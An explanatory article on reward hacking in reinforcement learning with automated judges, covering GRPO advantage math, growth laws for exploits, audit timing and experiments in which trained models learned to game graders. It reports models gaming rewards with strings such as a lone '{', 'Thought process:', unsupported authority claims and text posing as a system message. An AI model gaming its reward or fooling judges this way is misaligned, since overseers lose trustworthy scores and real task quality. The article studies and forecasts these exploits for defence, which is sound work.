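# Exploit Growth Versus Audit Evidence When Reinforcement Learning Uses an Automated Judge

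## Two processes that run during the same training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. For large language models, the scorer is often another program, because a training run produces far more text than people could read. The model improves where the scores follow quality, but training also reinforces whatever the scorer overrates, which is called reward hacking. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which one language model graded another's answers. The trained model ended up producing short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, because the grader kept accepting them.

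The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the possible outputs for each prompt. The automated judge, which takes few resources to run, scores every output, and that score is the training reward. The judge may be a language model, a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) or a weak test, such as a handful of checks on a computer program. An exploit is a kind of output that the judge scores well above its true worth.

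People who know the task can usually recognise an exploit when they see one. But they see only a small share of the outputs, and the policy keeps changing while they read. So whether their checks stop an exploit depends partly on timing.

### One training step

Most experiments on this problem use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method that compares each output with others for the same prompt. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as maths problems, and the policy samples several outputs for each one. The judge then scores every output, in the simplest case 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used eight outputs per problem to train a small language model with a judge as its only reward.

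Next, GRPO turns the scores into advantages. An output's advantage is a measure of how much better it scored than its comparison group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the judge accepts one output out of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the accepted output gets an advantage of about +2.5 and each of the others gets about −0.35. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted output gets about +0.35. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. The same reward therefore produces an advantage about seven times as large when one output in the group earns it as when seven do. This matters for exploits on hard problems, where few genuine attempts succeed.

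The step ends with an update to the model's parameters, which makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and outputs with negative advantages less probable, each roughly in proportion to its advantage. All prompts share the same parameters, so a habit that is rewarded on one problem tends to appear on others too. For a judge without errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the process as selection among types of output, in which probability moves from types that score below average to types that score above it. Its equations are the kind biologists use for competing variants in a population.

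Many set-ups also penalize the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model. With this KL penalty, the training objective is the mean reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in this form. A larger β increases the penalty for the same movement, and setting β = 0, as Lyu and colleagues do, removes it.

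Entropy measures how spread out the policy's output probabilities are. It is high when the probability is spread over many outputs, and close to zero when the policy gives nearly the same output every time. Exploration, which means sampling outputs the policy rarely produces, requires some entropy.

### Errors that average out and errors that compound

Every judge makes mistakes, and many do less harm than one might expect. The harm depends on whether the policy can learn to cause the mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the output is right or wrong, but not on its other features. A systematic error depends on the prompt and the output, for instance on a keyword, a format or closeness to the correct answer.

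Take a judge that accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, in both cases at random. Over many samples a right output earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The subtraction of the group mean removes the 0.2 that both have in common. What remains is a difference of 0.7 instead of 1, and it still favours right answers. Among the wrong outputs, moreover, no kind earns more than any other, so the errors give none of them a reason to spread. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the general factor as one minus the two error rates. (It is exact when GRPO only subtracts the mean; the division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

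Training can tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards. In one experiment in the review, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from about 5% to 72% on a maths test even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 76%. But a different model collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning, and in another study flipping a tenth of the individual rewards lowered performance by three to five points. These results support little more than the claim that wrong rewards mostly average out.

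One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems. With such a judge, seven real attempts at a hard problem may fail while the eighth output, "{", is accepted and receives the advantage of +2.5. The judge will probably accept the next brace as well, so later samples don't cancel the first reward. The update makes "{" more probable, so the next batch contains more braces and more of them are rewarded. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers.

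Egashira and colleagues tested the contrast directly. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, which are easy to check exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its usual level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number in the answer box. Gupta and Joshi report first-try accuracy of 0.6% in that case, against 85.6% with a sound checker. The initial rate of wrong acceptances was a poor predictor of these failures, because a checker can have a serious flaw that the untrained policy rarely triggers.

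*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a graded judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The noise corresponds to the random error, and a policy can learn to exploit the bias. In eight set-ups, the researchers added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. The policy came to exploit it in six of them, by step 68 in one case and only by step 478 in another. The threshold for exploitation combined score inflation with the frequency of the rewarded trick.

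### What an audit adds

An expert audit is a trusted but expensive check of one output, by a person or by a strong verifier such as a full suite of software tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even careful monitoring of the training run cannot, in general, replace such audits. Imagine two worlds with the same judge, prompts and starting policy, where every output the judge accepts is correct in one world but some are wrong in the other. The judge returns the same scores in both worlds, so training runs the same way, and a monitor that uses only the prompts, outputs, scores and parameters cannot distinguish them.

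Someone who reads the outputs and sees only "{" repeated will know something is wrong. But that reader is using knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, and has in effect carried out an audit. The judge's own scores can still look excellent. In a test by Moya and colleagues, the judge checked only the last two digits of an answer. They started from a model that already produced some exploits. After training, the judge accepted 99.4% of its outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

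Auditing every output would take too much expert time. Each main run by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 outputs, or 76,800 outputs. At an assumed five minutes per output, which is low for a long proof or a medical answer, an expert would need 6,400 hours to check them all and 64 hours to check 1%.

A verdict affects training only if it changes a reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in coding tasks. A check that takes little compute scores every output, and a stronger program then audits some of those that passed. If an audited output is an exploit and the audit labels it as one, this counts as a catch, and a correction value c replaces the judge's score before GRPO computes the advantages. If the audit finds the output sound, the reward doesn't change.

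If an expert catches the lone brace in the group of eight and c = 0, all eight rewards are equal. The advantages are then zero, so the update no longer favours the brace. A negative c would make the update discourage it. Exploits that no expert checks keep their full reward, and when audits are few, nearly all exploits go unchecked.

### The two clocks

Exploits spread and are caught at different rates. The exploit share p, the fraction of sampled outputs that are exploits, rises with every update, and the rise compounds because rewarding exploits in one batch makes them more common in the next. Catches accumulate with every audit, at a rate that depends on both p and the audit share q, the fraction of outputs that experts check, since random audits find exploits only as often as the policy produces them. While the exploit is rare, experts read many ordinary outputs before they find it. Once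 it is common, they find it almost immediately, but by then it accounts for a large part of the reward.

The audits succeed if they reverse the growth in the exploit share before it reaches a stated level. They fail if the share reaches that level first, even if the experts have already caught a few exploits. The level must be stated because researchers choose very different ones. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) place onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs are exploits. Lyu and colleagues require a rise of only five percentage points, sustained over two successive evaluations, and count only exploits that the judge accepts. The same audits could therefore fail by Lyu and colleagues' standard but succeed by the one in *SimHack*. Deng and colleagues also cite an August 2026 Anthropic post, which observed that exploits had begun to outpace the ability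 to filter or fix them.

A single example with fixed numbers makes the race easier to follow:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | outputs that the policy samples per training step | 512 |
| p0 | exploit share at the start | 0.1% |
| q | audit share | 1%, or about 5 audits per step |
| s | growth rate: the increase per step in the log odds of the exploit share, ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.23 |

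At the start, about 0.1% of the policy's outputs are exploits, or roughly one every two steps. If that share stayed constant, random audits would sample an exploit about once every 195 steps. But with s = 0.23, the odds of an exploit grow by roughly a quarter at each step, which would raise the share from 0.1% to half of all outputs in about 30 steps. The experts check around 150 outputs in that time.

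The example is hypothetical. Its growth rate is based on one small experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), where a bonus for the word "midnight" made the word spread through the stories of a model with one billion parameters. The experimenters planted that bonus, so it was not a judge's mistake. Rarer words in the same series spread about half as fast, so a growth rate of 0.23 may well be too high for an exploit that starts at 0.1%. The example also favors the audits by assuming that each verdict comes back before the step's update, which a program can manage but a person often can't.

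## How fast a rewarded exploit grows

The running example assumes a training algorithm that raises the log odds of the exploit share by 0.23 at every step. One standard update rule does this, and the exploit reaches half of all outputs in 30 steps. The same exploit takes about 1,100 steps under another rule, even if it spreads just as fast once it is common.

Both results depend on the simplification that the policy is a mixture of two behaviours, exploits and everything else, and that training changes only their proportions. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that comes close to this description. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", about half the time each. Alice answered correctly when a question carried label A and refused when it carried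 label B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on label-A questions alone, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero, because Alice still refused them. Real exploits fit the description less well, because nobody separates them from the rest of the policy in advance.

### Constant growth in the log odds

If exploits earn Δ more than other outputs and make up a share p of the batch, they earn (1 − p)Δ more than the batch average. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection in biology, a type's share changes in proportion to its current share and to its lead over the average:

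dp/dt = η p (1 − p) Δ

Here η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. The log odds L = ln(p / (1 − p)) change by dp / (p(1 − p)), so the two factors that contain p cancel:

dL/dt = ηΔ = s

With a constant reward edge, the log odds therefore rise along a straight line, and the share follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p0) / p0) · e^(−st))

The share reaches one half when the log odds reach zero, after ln((1 − p0) / p0) / s steps. In the running example this is 6.91 / 0.23, or 30 steps. It passes 5% after 17 steps and 99% after 50, so the threshold chosen for onset matters here about as much as a large difference in the starting share.

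If training follows this logistic law, rarity gives very little protection, because growth time depends on the starting share only through its logarithm. At s = 0.23, an exploit that is ten times rarer takes only 10 more steps, and one that is half as common takes 3 more. Halving the reward edge doubles the total time.

Barzdukas and colleagues show that the law follows from natural-gradient updates. These measure step size by how much the output probabilities change, rather than by how far the parameters move as in ordinary gradient updates, so the parameters can move far where this barely alters the outputs. *Rate or Fate?* derives the same equation from a step that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous step's policy. (The KL penalty β instead uses the distance from a fixed reference model.) Such a step multiplies each type's probability by e^(η × advantage)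 and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds of an exploit therefore grow by a factor of e^s per step, or 1.26 in the example.

### Why rarity can cost much more

Language models produce probabilities through the softmax function. It takes a score for each alternative, called a logit, exponentiates it and divides by the sum. If training follows the plain gradient of the mean reward with respect to these logits, the update has a simple exact form, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) set out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*:

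change in the logit of an action = η × (probability of the action) × (its reward − mean reward)

The probability at the front is what separates this rule from the replicator equation. For exploits, the logit rises by η p(1 − p)Δ, and the logit of everything else falls by the same amount. If a stands for 2ηΔ, the log odds and the share change as follows:

dL/dt = a p (1 − p)

dp/dt = a p² (1 − p)²

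While p is small, the second equation is nearly dp/dt = a p², which means that 1/p falls by a at every step. An exploit that starts at 0.1% begins with 1/p = 1,000 and has to work that number down to almost nothing, so its takeoff time is close to 1/(a p0). The exact time to one half is

[(1 − p0)/p0 − p0/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] / a

Setting a = 0.92 allows a fair comparison of the two laws, because the log odds then rise by 0.23 per step at p = 50% in both.

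| Starting share | Steps to 50%, logistic law | Steps to 50%, 1/p0 law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 118 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1,101 |

The extra factor of p comes from sampling. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that sampling an output once changes its logit by η(1 − P)A, where P is the output's probability and A its advantage. The factor 1 − P is 0.999 at a share of 0.1% and 0.5 at a share of 50%, so a rare output's logit changes by nearly the full ηA each time it is sampled. But a policy that samples 512 outputs per step produces an exploit about once every two steps at a 0.1% share and 256 times per step at a 50% share. The plain gradient adds up these changes, and the total for a rare exploit is small because it is seldom sampled.

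To get logistic growth from samples, an algorithm would have to divide each update by the probability of the sampled output. For an output with a probability of 0.1%, this multiplies the update by 1,000. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out of the plain softmax update but stays in the replicator update, which therefore varies more from sample to sample.

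*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the slow start in a game of matching pennies. The learner wins a round by choosing the same side as its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails from then on. By the time of the switch, the learner rarely plays tails, and the plain gradient raises the logit for tails slowly even though tails now wins every round. Hedge, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator equation, switches quickly. When a third option that always loses was added, the plain gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant. A rare exploit that the judge overrates is in the same position as tails after the switch.

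Under the plain gradient, an exploit can become less common even when it has the highest reward. Suppose exploits get a reward of 1 and make up 2% of outputs, good answers get 0.9 and make up 70%, and bad answers get 0.1 and make up 28%. (The three reward values are from an illustration by Mei and colleagues.) The average reward is 0.678, so exploits grow at a relative rate of 0.32η under the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, they shrink at a relative rate of 0.06η because the logit of the common good answers rises much faster than theirs. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this decline is temporary and the action with the highest reward eventually takes nearly all the probability.

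There is some dispute over whether GRPO follows the plain gradient's law or the natural gradient's. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, note that the natural gradient underlies PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its limit on the size of each update. They construct problems with at most three actions per state in which the plain gradient takes an impractically large number of steps and the natural gradient does not. Those problems involve long chains of decisions, however, while a judge scores a whole answer once. *Rate or Fate?* calculates that PPO's limit does not affect the leading term when steps are small, so GRPO keeps the plain gradient's squared factor. Neither analysis includes the optimizer, which in most language-model training is Adam. Adam enlarges the steps of parameters whose recent gradients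 were small, which probably reduces the penalty on rare behaviour.

### Why hard prompts push an exploit hardest

GRPO doesn't use the reward edge directly, because it first rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose the judge accepts k of the K outputs in a group. The mean reward is k/K, so an accepted output lies (K − k)/K above it. The squared deviations of all K outputs add up to k(K − k)/K. Division by K − 1 gives the variance, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The advantage of an accepted output is therefore

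A = sqrt( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K k) )

and that of a rejected output is −A × k/(K − k). For groups of eight:

| Accepted outputs (k) | Advantage of each accepted output | Advantage of each rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

The formula treats an exploit the same as a genuine solution. The lone brace on a hard problem was the case k = 1. On an easy prompt, six honest attempts may succeed alongside the exploit. All seven then receive +0.35, so the exploit is reinforced no more than the six genuine solutions.

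Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which their starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Among twelve pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven produced an exploit only on the hard problems, and none produced one only on the easy problems. Growth also depends on how often the policy produces an exploit and the judge accepts it, but on easy problems even patterns with plenty of early rewards did not become more common.

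As an exploit spreads through a group of outputs, each copy receives a smaller advantage, but the number of copies grows. Their total advantage is k × A, where k is the number of accepted outputs and A is the advantage each receives. In a group of eight, the total is 2.5 for one accepted output, 3.7 for four and 2.5 for seven, so it is largest when the judge accepts half the group.

This rescaling also changes the growth law. In *Rate or Fate?*, the plain-gradient rate is divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If exploits are the only outputs that the judge accepts on a prompt, that standard deviation is sqrt(p(1 − p)), and the equation becomes

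dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The time an exploit takes to reach one half then scales as 1/sqrt(p0), between the logistic law and the 1/p0 law. An exploit that starts 100 times rarer takes about 10 times as long. But the equation assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.47, so once an exploit is much rarer than one in eight, greater rarity no longer raises its advantage, and its growth should be closer to the 1/p0 law.

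### A test with planted words

The only data so far for comparing these laws over a wide range of starting shares come from a report that Prime Intellect published itself in May 2026, together with an offer of free credits on its training service. In each training run, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word. Each run used a batch of 128 outputs over 100 steps, and the researchers recorded when half of the stories contained the rewarded word.

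The table compares the results with the three laws. The logistic column uses s = 0.23. The other two columns each use the learning rate that makes "midnight" take its observed 18 steps.

| Word | Starting share | Observed steps to 50% | Logistic | 1/sqrt(p0) | 1/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
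| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 | 84 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 57 | 161 |

The logistic law fits well at starting rates of 1.56% and above, but this is based on only two words and one adjustable number. (A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of the stories.) Below 1% the law clearly fails. It predicts 25 steps for "copper", which took 45, and 28 for "Tuesday", which was still at 47.7% when the run ended. The 1/p0 law predicts too many steps, and the square-root law does best in the middle of the range.

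Measurement error in the starting shares does not explain the logistic law's poor fit. The shares are all multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from counts in 640 stories, with "Tuesday" in one story and "copper" in two. Such counts are very rough, but for the logistic law to predict 45 steps, the true share of "copper" would have to be about one in 31,000. The chance of finding it in two of 640 stories would then be around one in 5,000.

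A better explanation is that a batch of 128 stories often contained none of the rare words. At the start, "midnight" appeared about twice per step but "Tuesday" only once in five steps, and training can't reinforce a word in a step where it never appears. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to this kind of early search phase. *Rate or Fate?* compares the randomness of small samples to genetic drift, in which a rare variant can vanish or spread by luck. The words also differ in how easily they fit the stories. "Copper" fits into a forest story as a copper key, whereas rewarding "Tuesday" produced different kinds of stories. Nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20.

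In a second set of runs, the researchers rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to satisfy stated rules, such as a fixed number of sentences. They report that "silver" at first stays near zero, as does the variance of the hidden reward within a group. Then the word climbs to about half of the outputs in roughly 20 steps. Finally it passes one half for good, and the variance collapses because nearly every output now earns the bonus. If "near zero" means about 1%, the logistic law gives a climb of 20 steps at s = 0.23. So an exploit may well grow logistically once it reaches about 1%, after a slower start whose length is hard to predict. If so, 30 steps is closer to a minimum than to an expected time for the running example, which starts at 0.1%.

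In every run where the exploit took over, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the final phase. At the peak, 34% to 58% of the outputs contained "silver". The variance of a bonus that is either present or absent is p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs that earn it. This is largest at p = 50% and still 90% of its maximum at p = 34%. Any of the growth laws would produce this peak. The peak may be a useful warning sign if the hidden reward can be measured separately, but by then about half the outputs contain the exploit.

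How much the policy could still learn from the stated task also affected the speed:

| Stated task | Task score during training | Steps until half the outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule at once | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest rule | at its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

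GRPO's rescaling offers a possible reason. The total reward was (1 − w) × task score + w × bonus, with a fixed weight w. If every output in a group has the same task score, only the bonus varies. Its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation are then both proportional to w, and w cancels. A bonus worth 1% of the reward produces the same advantages as one worth all of it. When task scores differ within the group, they add to the standard deviation and dilute the bonus. (In a trainer that only subtracts the mean, w doesn't cancel, and this reason falls away.)

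The same mechanism can make a protective rule backfire. When Prime Intellect forbade the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the rule was so hard to follow that the task score stalled and the exploit spread further. An instruction not to write about metals also sped up the exploit, from 64 steps to 41 in the 1B model and from 66 to 53 in a 3B model. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely from the start. Under the 1/p0 law, a starting share about 1.6 times higher would be enough to explain the 23-step difference in the 1B model, whereas the logistic law at s = 0.23 would require starting odds about 200 times higher, which is hard to believe.

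### When judge errors slow learning and when they reverse it

All these laws assume a positive reward edge, which random errors by the judge don't create. *Rate or Fate?* finds that the effect of these errors depends on J, which is one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates, as in the earlier example.

If w now stands for the share of wrong outputs and σ for the standard deviation of the reward, GRPO changes w at the rate

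dw/dt = −η (J/σ) [w(1 − w)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong outputs die out or take over. The size of J affects only how fast this happens. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge.

In the paper's experiment, researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. They randomly flipped the verdicts of a test program. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

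| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training switches from improving the model to degrading it at the value of J that the theory predicts. The claim that errors don't affect the final result has less support, because the noisier runs ended lower and the paper leaves open where they would have ended with more training. The speeds don't quite match the theory either. With J = −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability in the time it took to gain two or three points with J = 0.3. The paper suggests that the true J was even lower than −0.1 because failing models wrote overlong answers, which the trainer cut off and scored as zero.

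Random flips also leave out errors that the policy can learn to cause. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) kept the error rate fixed and changed only the pattern of the errors. It scored how well the resulting update agreed with the update from correct rewards, where 1 means full agreement. With random errors on 20% of the outputs, the score was 1.01. With errors that followed a rule shared across prompts, the score was 0.29 at the same rate and −0.13 at 31%, where the update pointed away from the correct one. Gupta and Joshi find the same difference between random and systematic errors in their review, except that systematic errors the policy cannot trigger tend to do gradual or limited damage.

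An exploit can also change J during a run. For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J = 0.7, but always accepts one exploit that is rare at first. As the exploit displaces other wrong answers, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rises. When the exploit makes up seven eighths of wrong answers, that rate reaches 90% and J is zero. As the exploit's share grows further, J becomes negative and approaches −0.1.

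The replicator equation predicts when this happens. Suppose 16% of the answers are right at the start, 0.1% are exploits, and exploits gain on ordinary wrong answers at 0.23 per step. Exploits have an edge of 0.8 over ordinary wrong answers but only 0.1 over right ones, so they gain on right answers at only 0.029 per step. Accuracy climbs to about 98% by step 38, when J reaches zero and the exploit share is still below 2%. Accuracy then declines, slowly at first, and by about step 177 half of the answers are exploits.

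## What decides which exploit starts growing, and when

A growth law describes an exploit that already earns rewards. Before that comes a search phase, in which the policy has to sample the exploit and the judge has to accept it. Lyu and colleagues measure the speed of this search by an exploit's exposure, the number of rewarded copies to expect per training step at the start:

exposure = outputs per step × fraction of outputs that are this exploit × fraction of its copies that the judge accepts

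In the running example (512 outputs per step, 0.1% of them exploits), the exposure is about 0.26 if the judge accepts half of the exploits. The first reward then arrives after four steps on average, but the wait varies widely by chance. Nearly a quarter of runs get the reward in the first step, and one in ten waits more than nine steps.

Many patterns that a judge would accept are much rarer than this. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers to maths problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and found 19 that contained any of 14 kinds of exploit known to fool judges. At that rate, training with 256 outputs per step would produce one such answer about every 36 steps. When they trained the same model for 300 steps against a judge with known weaknesses, it produced five such answers in 76,800 outputs, and no exploit became common.

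### Exposure as a forecast

Lyu and colleagues had to make exploits more common to see them take hold within 300 steps. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with exploits such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", the single word "True" or a text posing as a system message, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Each of the 14 exploit patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions of the data and rotated the percentages so that each pattern appeared at each percentage once.

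Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers measured both factors. They submitted one fixed string per pattern to each judge on 471 problems, and they sampled 4,000 outputs from each fine-tuned policy, about 5% of what a training run produces. They then carried out 36 main runs. Of these, 24 were split among four judges, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Another nine, all on hard problems, were split among three additional judges, which the researchers used only to test whether the forecast carries over. The last three runs were controls without seeded exploits.

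In 12 of the 36 runs, an exploit reached the study's onset threshold, a sustained rise of five percentage points. The table compares four scores available before training. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a pattern that later reached the threshold above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | Named the first exploit (of 12 runs) | AUROC (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
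| Judge's acceptance of the pattern alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's starting rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Acceptance alone is a fairly good guide to which patterns spread. It is a much worse guide to which one spreads first, because a judge may readily accept several strings while the policy produces only some of them. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit to grow had neither the highest acceptance nor the highest starting rate.

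Overall accuracy was not a useful warning sign. One judge, fine-tuned by its developers for checking answers, was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was fine-tuned from was right on 93.3%. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Two judges from 2026 differ just as much. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost no other string. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems, and every exposure was so low that the researchers did not train against that judge.

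Egashira and colleagues found that training can even turn out worse with a checker that has a lower error rate. One of their checkers accepted wrong sums that were close to the correct value on either side, and the model's accuracy merely levelled off too low. A checker that made this mistake asymmetrically accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it led to collapse. The symmetric checker's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so the rate measured before training was soon of little use.

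### How many rewards it takes

Across the 12 runs, the onset step was close to inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula is

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

so an exposure of 2 gives about step 138 and an exposure of 4 about step 68. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. On hard problems, an exploit took hold in 12 of the 13 runs where at least one pattern reached that level and in none of the eight where none did.

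We would expect the inverse relation if each exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before onset. Each rewarded sample of a rare output raises its logit by about the same amount, so a given rise in log odds takes about the same number of rewards for every pattern. The pattern that receives rewards fastest reaches that rise first. In the experiment, the exploits had received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. These counts come from one set-up, with 256 outputs per step and one learning rate, and would change if either changed.

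Most of the scatter in onsets around the formula must come from differences in how much each reward achieved, or from small early differences that later growth enlarged. Sampling luck is too small to explain it, because a random count of around 300 varies by only about 6% from run to run, while the onsets scattered by a factor of about 1.5.

Lyu and colleagues used six additional runs to compare exposure with each of its factors as a predictor. In each run, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the patterns so that the policy produced one more often while the judge accepted the other more readily. They recorded the forecast before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, all on hard problems.

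| Pair | Pattern | Starting rate | Judge accepts | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that the answer can be proven, with no work | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| 3 | Claim that the answer can be proven, with no work | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
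| 3 | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first, and its onset fell within the predicted range. But the ranges were wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly double it, and all six onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

The "{" in the second pair gives a rough growth rate for a real judge's mistake. If the judge kept accepting it on 69% of problems, its share of all outputs had to rise from 2.46% to about 9.7% to meet the threshold. In that case, its log odds rose by 1.45 in 30 to 40 steps, or about 0.04 per step. That is between a sixth and a fifth of the 0.23 per step in the running example. At 0.04 per step, an exploit would take about 173 steps to grow from 0.1% to half of all outputs, even under the logistic law.

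### When rewards do not lead to growth

On easy problems, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed flat, although this is almost five times the level at which exploits took hold on hard ones. Exposure counts the rewards that a pattern collects but not the penalties for its rejected copies. Let f be the fraction of a pattern's copies that the judge accepts and q the fraction of all the policy's outputs that it accepts. An accepted copy receives an advantage of (1 − q)/σ and a rejected one −q/σ, where σ = sqrt(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average over all copies is

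[f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q] / σ = (f − q) / σ

So a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average output. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An exploit with f = 63% has an average advantage of about +1 when q is 21% and about zero when q is 64%. Exploits therefore stay flat on easy problems for two reasons: each accepted exploit gets a smaller advantage, as described earlier, and the judge accepts exploits almost no more often than honest work.

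Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by the starting rate to get a second score. This raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the second score ranks the flat patterns on easy problems lower. Neither score has any fitted parameters.

The difference also showed when they repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as if someone had repaired that flaw in the judge. Exposure named the first exploit in three of the four. In the fourth it favoured the text posing as a system message, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems, against 26% of the policy's outputs overall. That gives an average advantage of only 0.09, and the pattern never grew. The claim of authority, accepted on 61% of problems, has an average advantage of 0.80 and took hold instead. (The second score did not name it either, but it ranked the pattern second, where exposure ranked it third.)

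These runs suggest that repairing exploits one at a time may not stop them. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original first exploit, another took hold after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change the first exploit.

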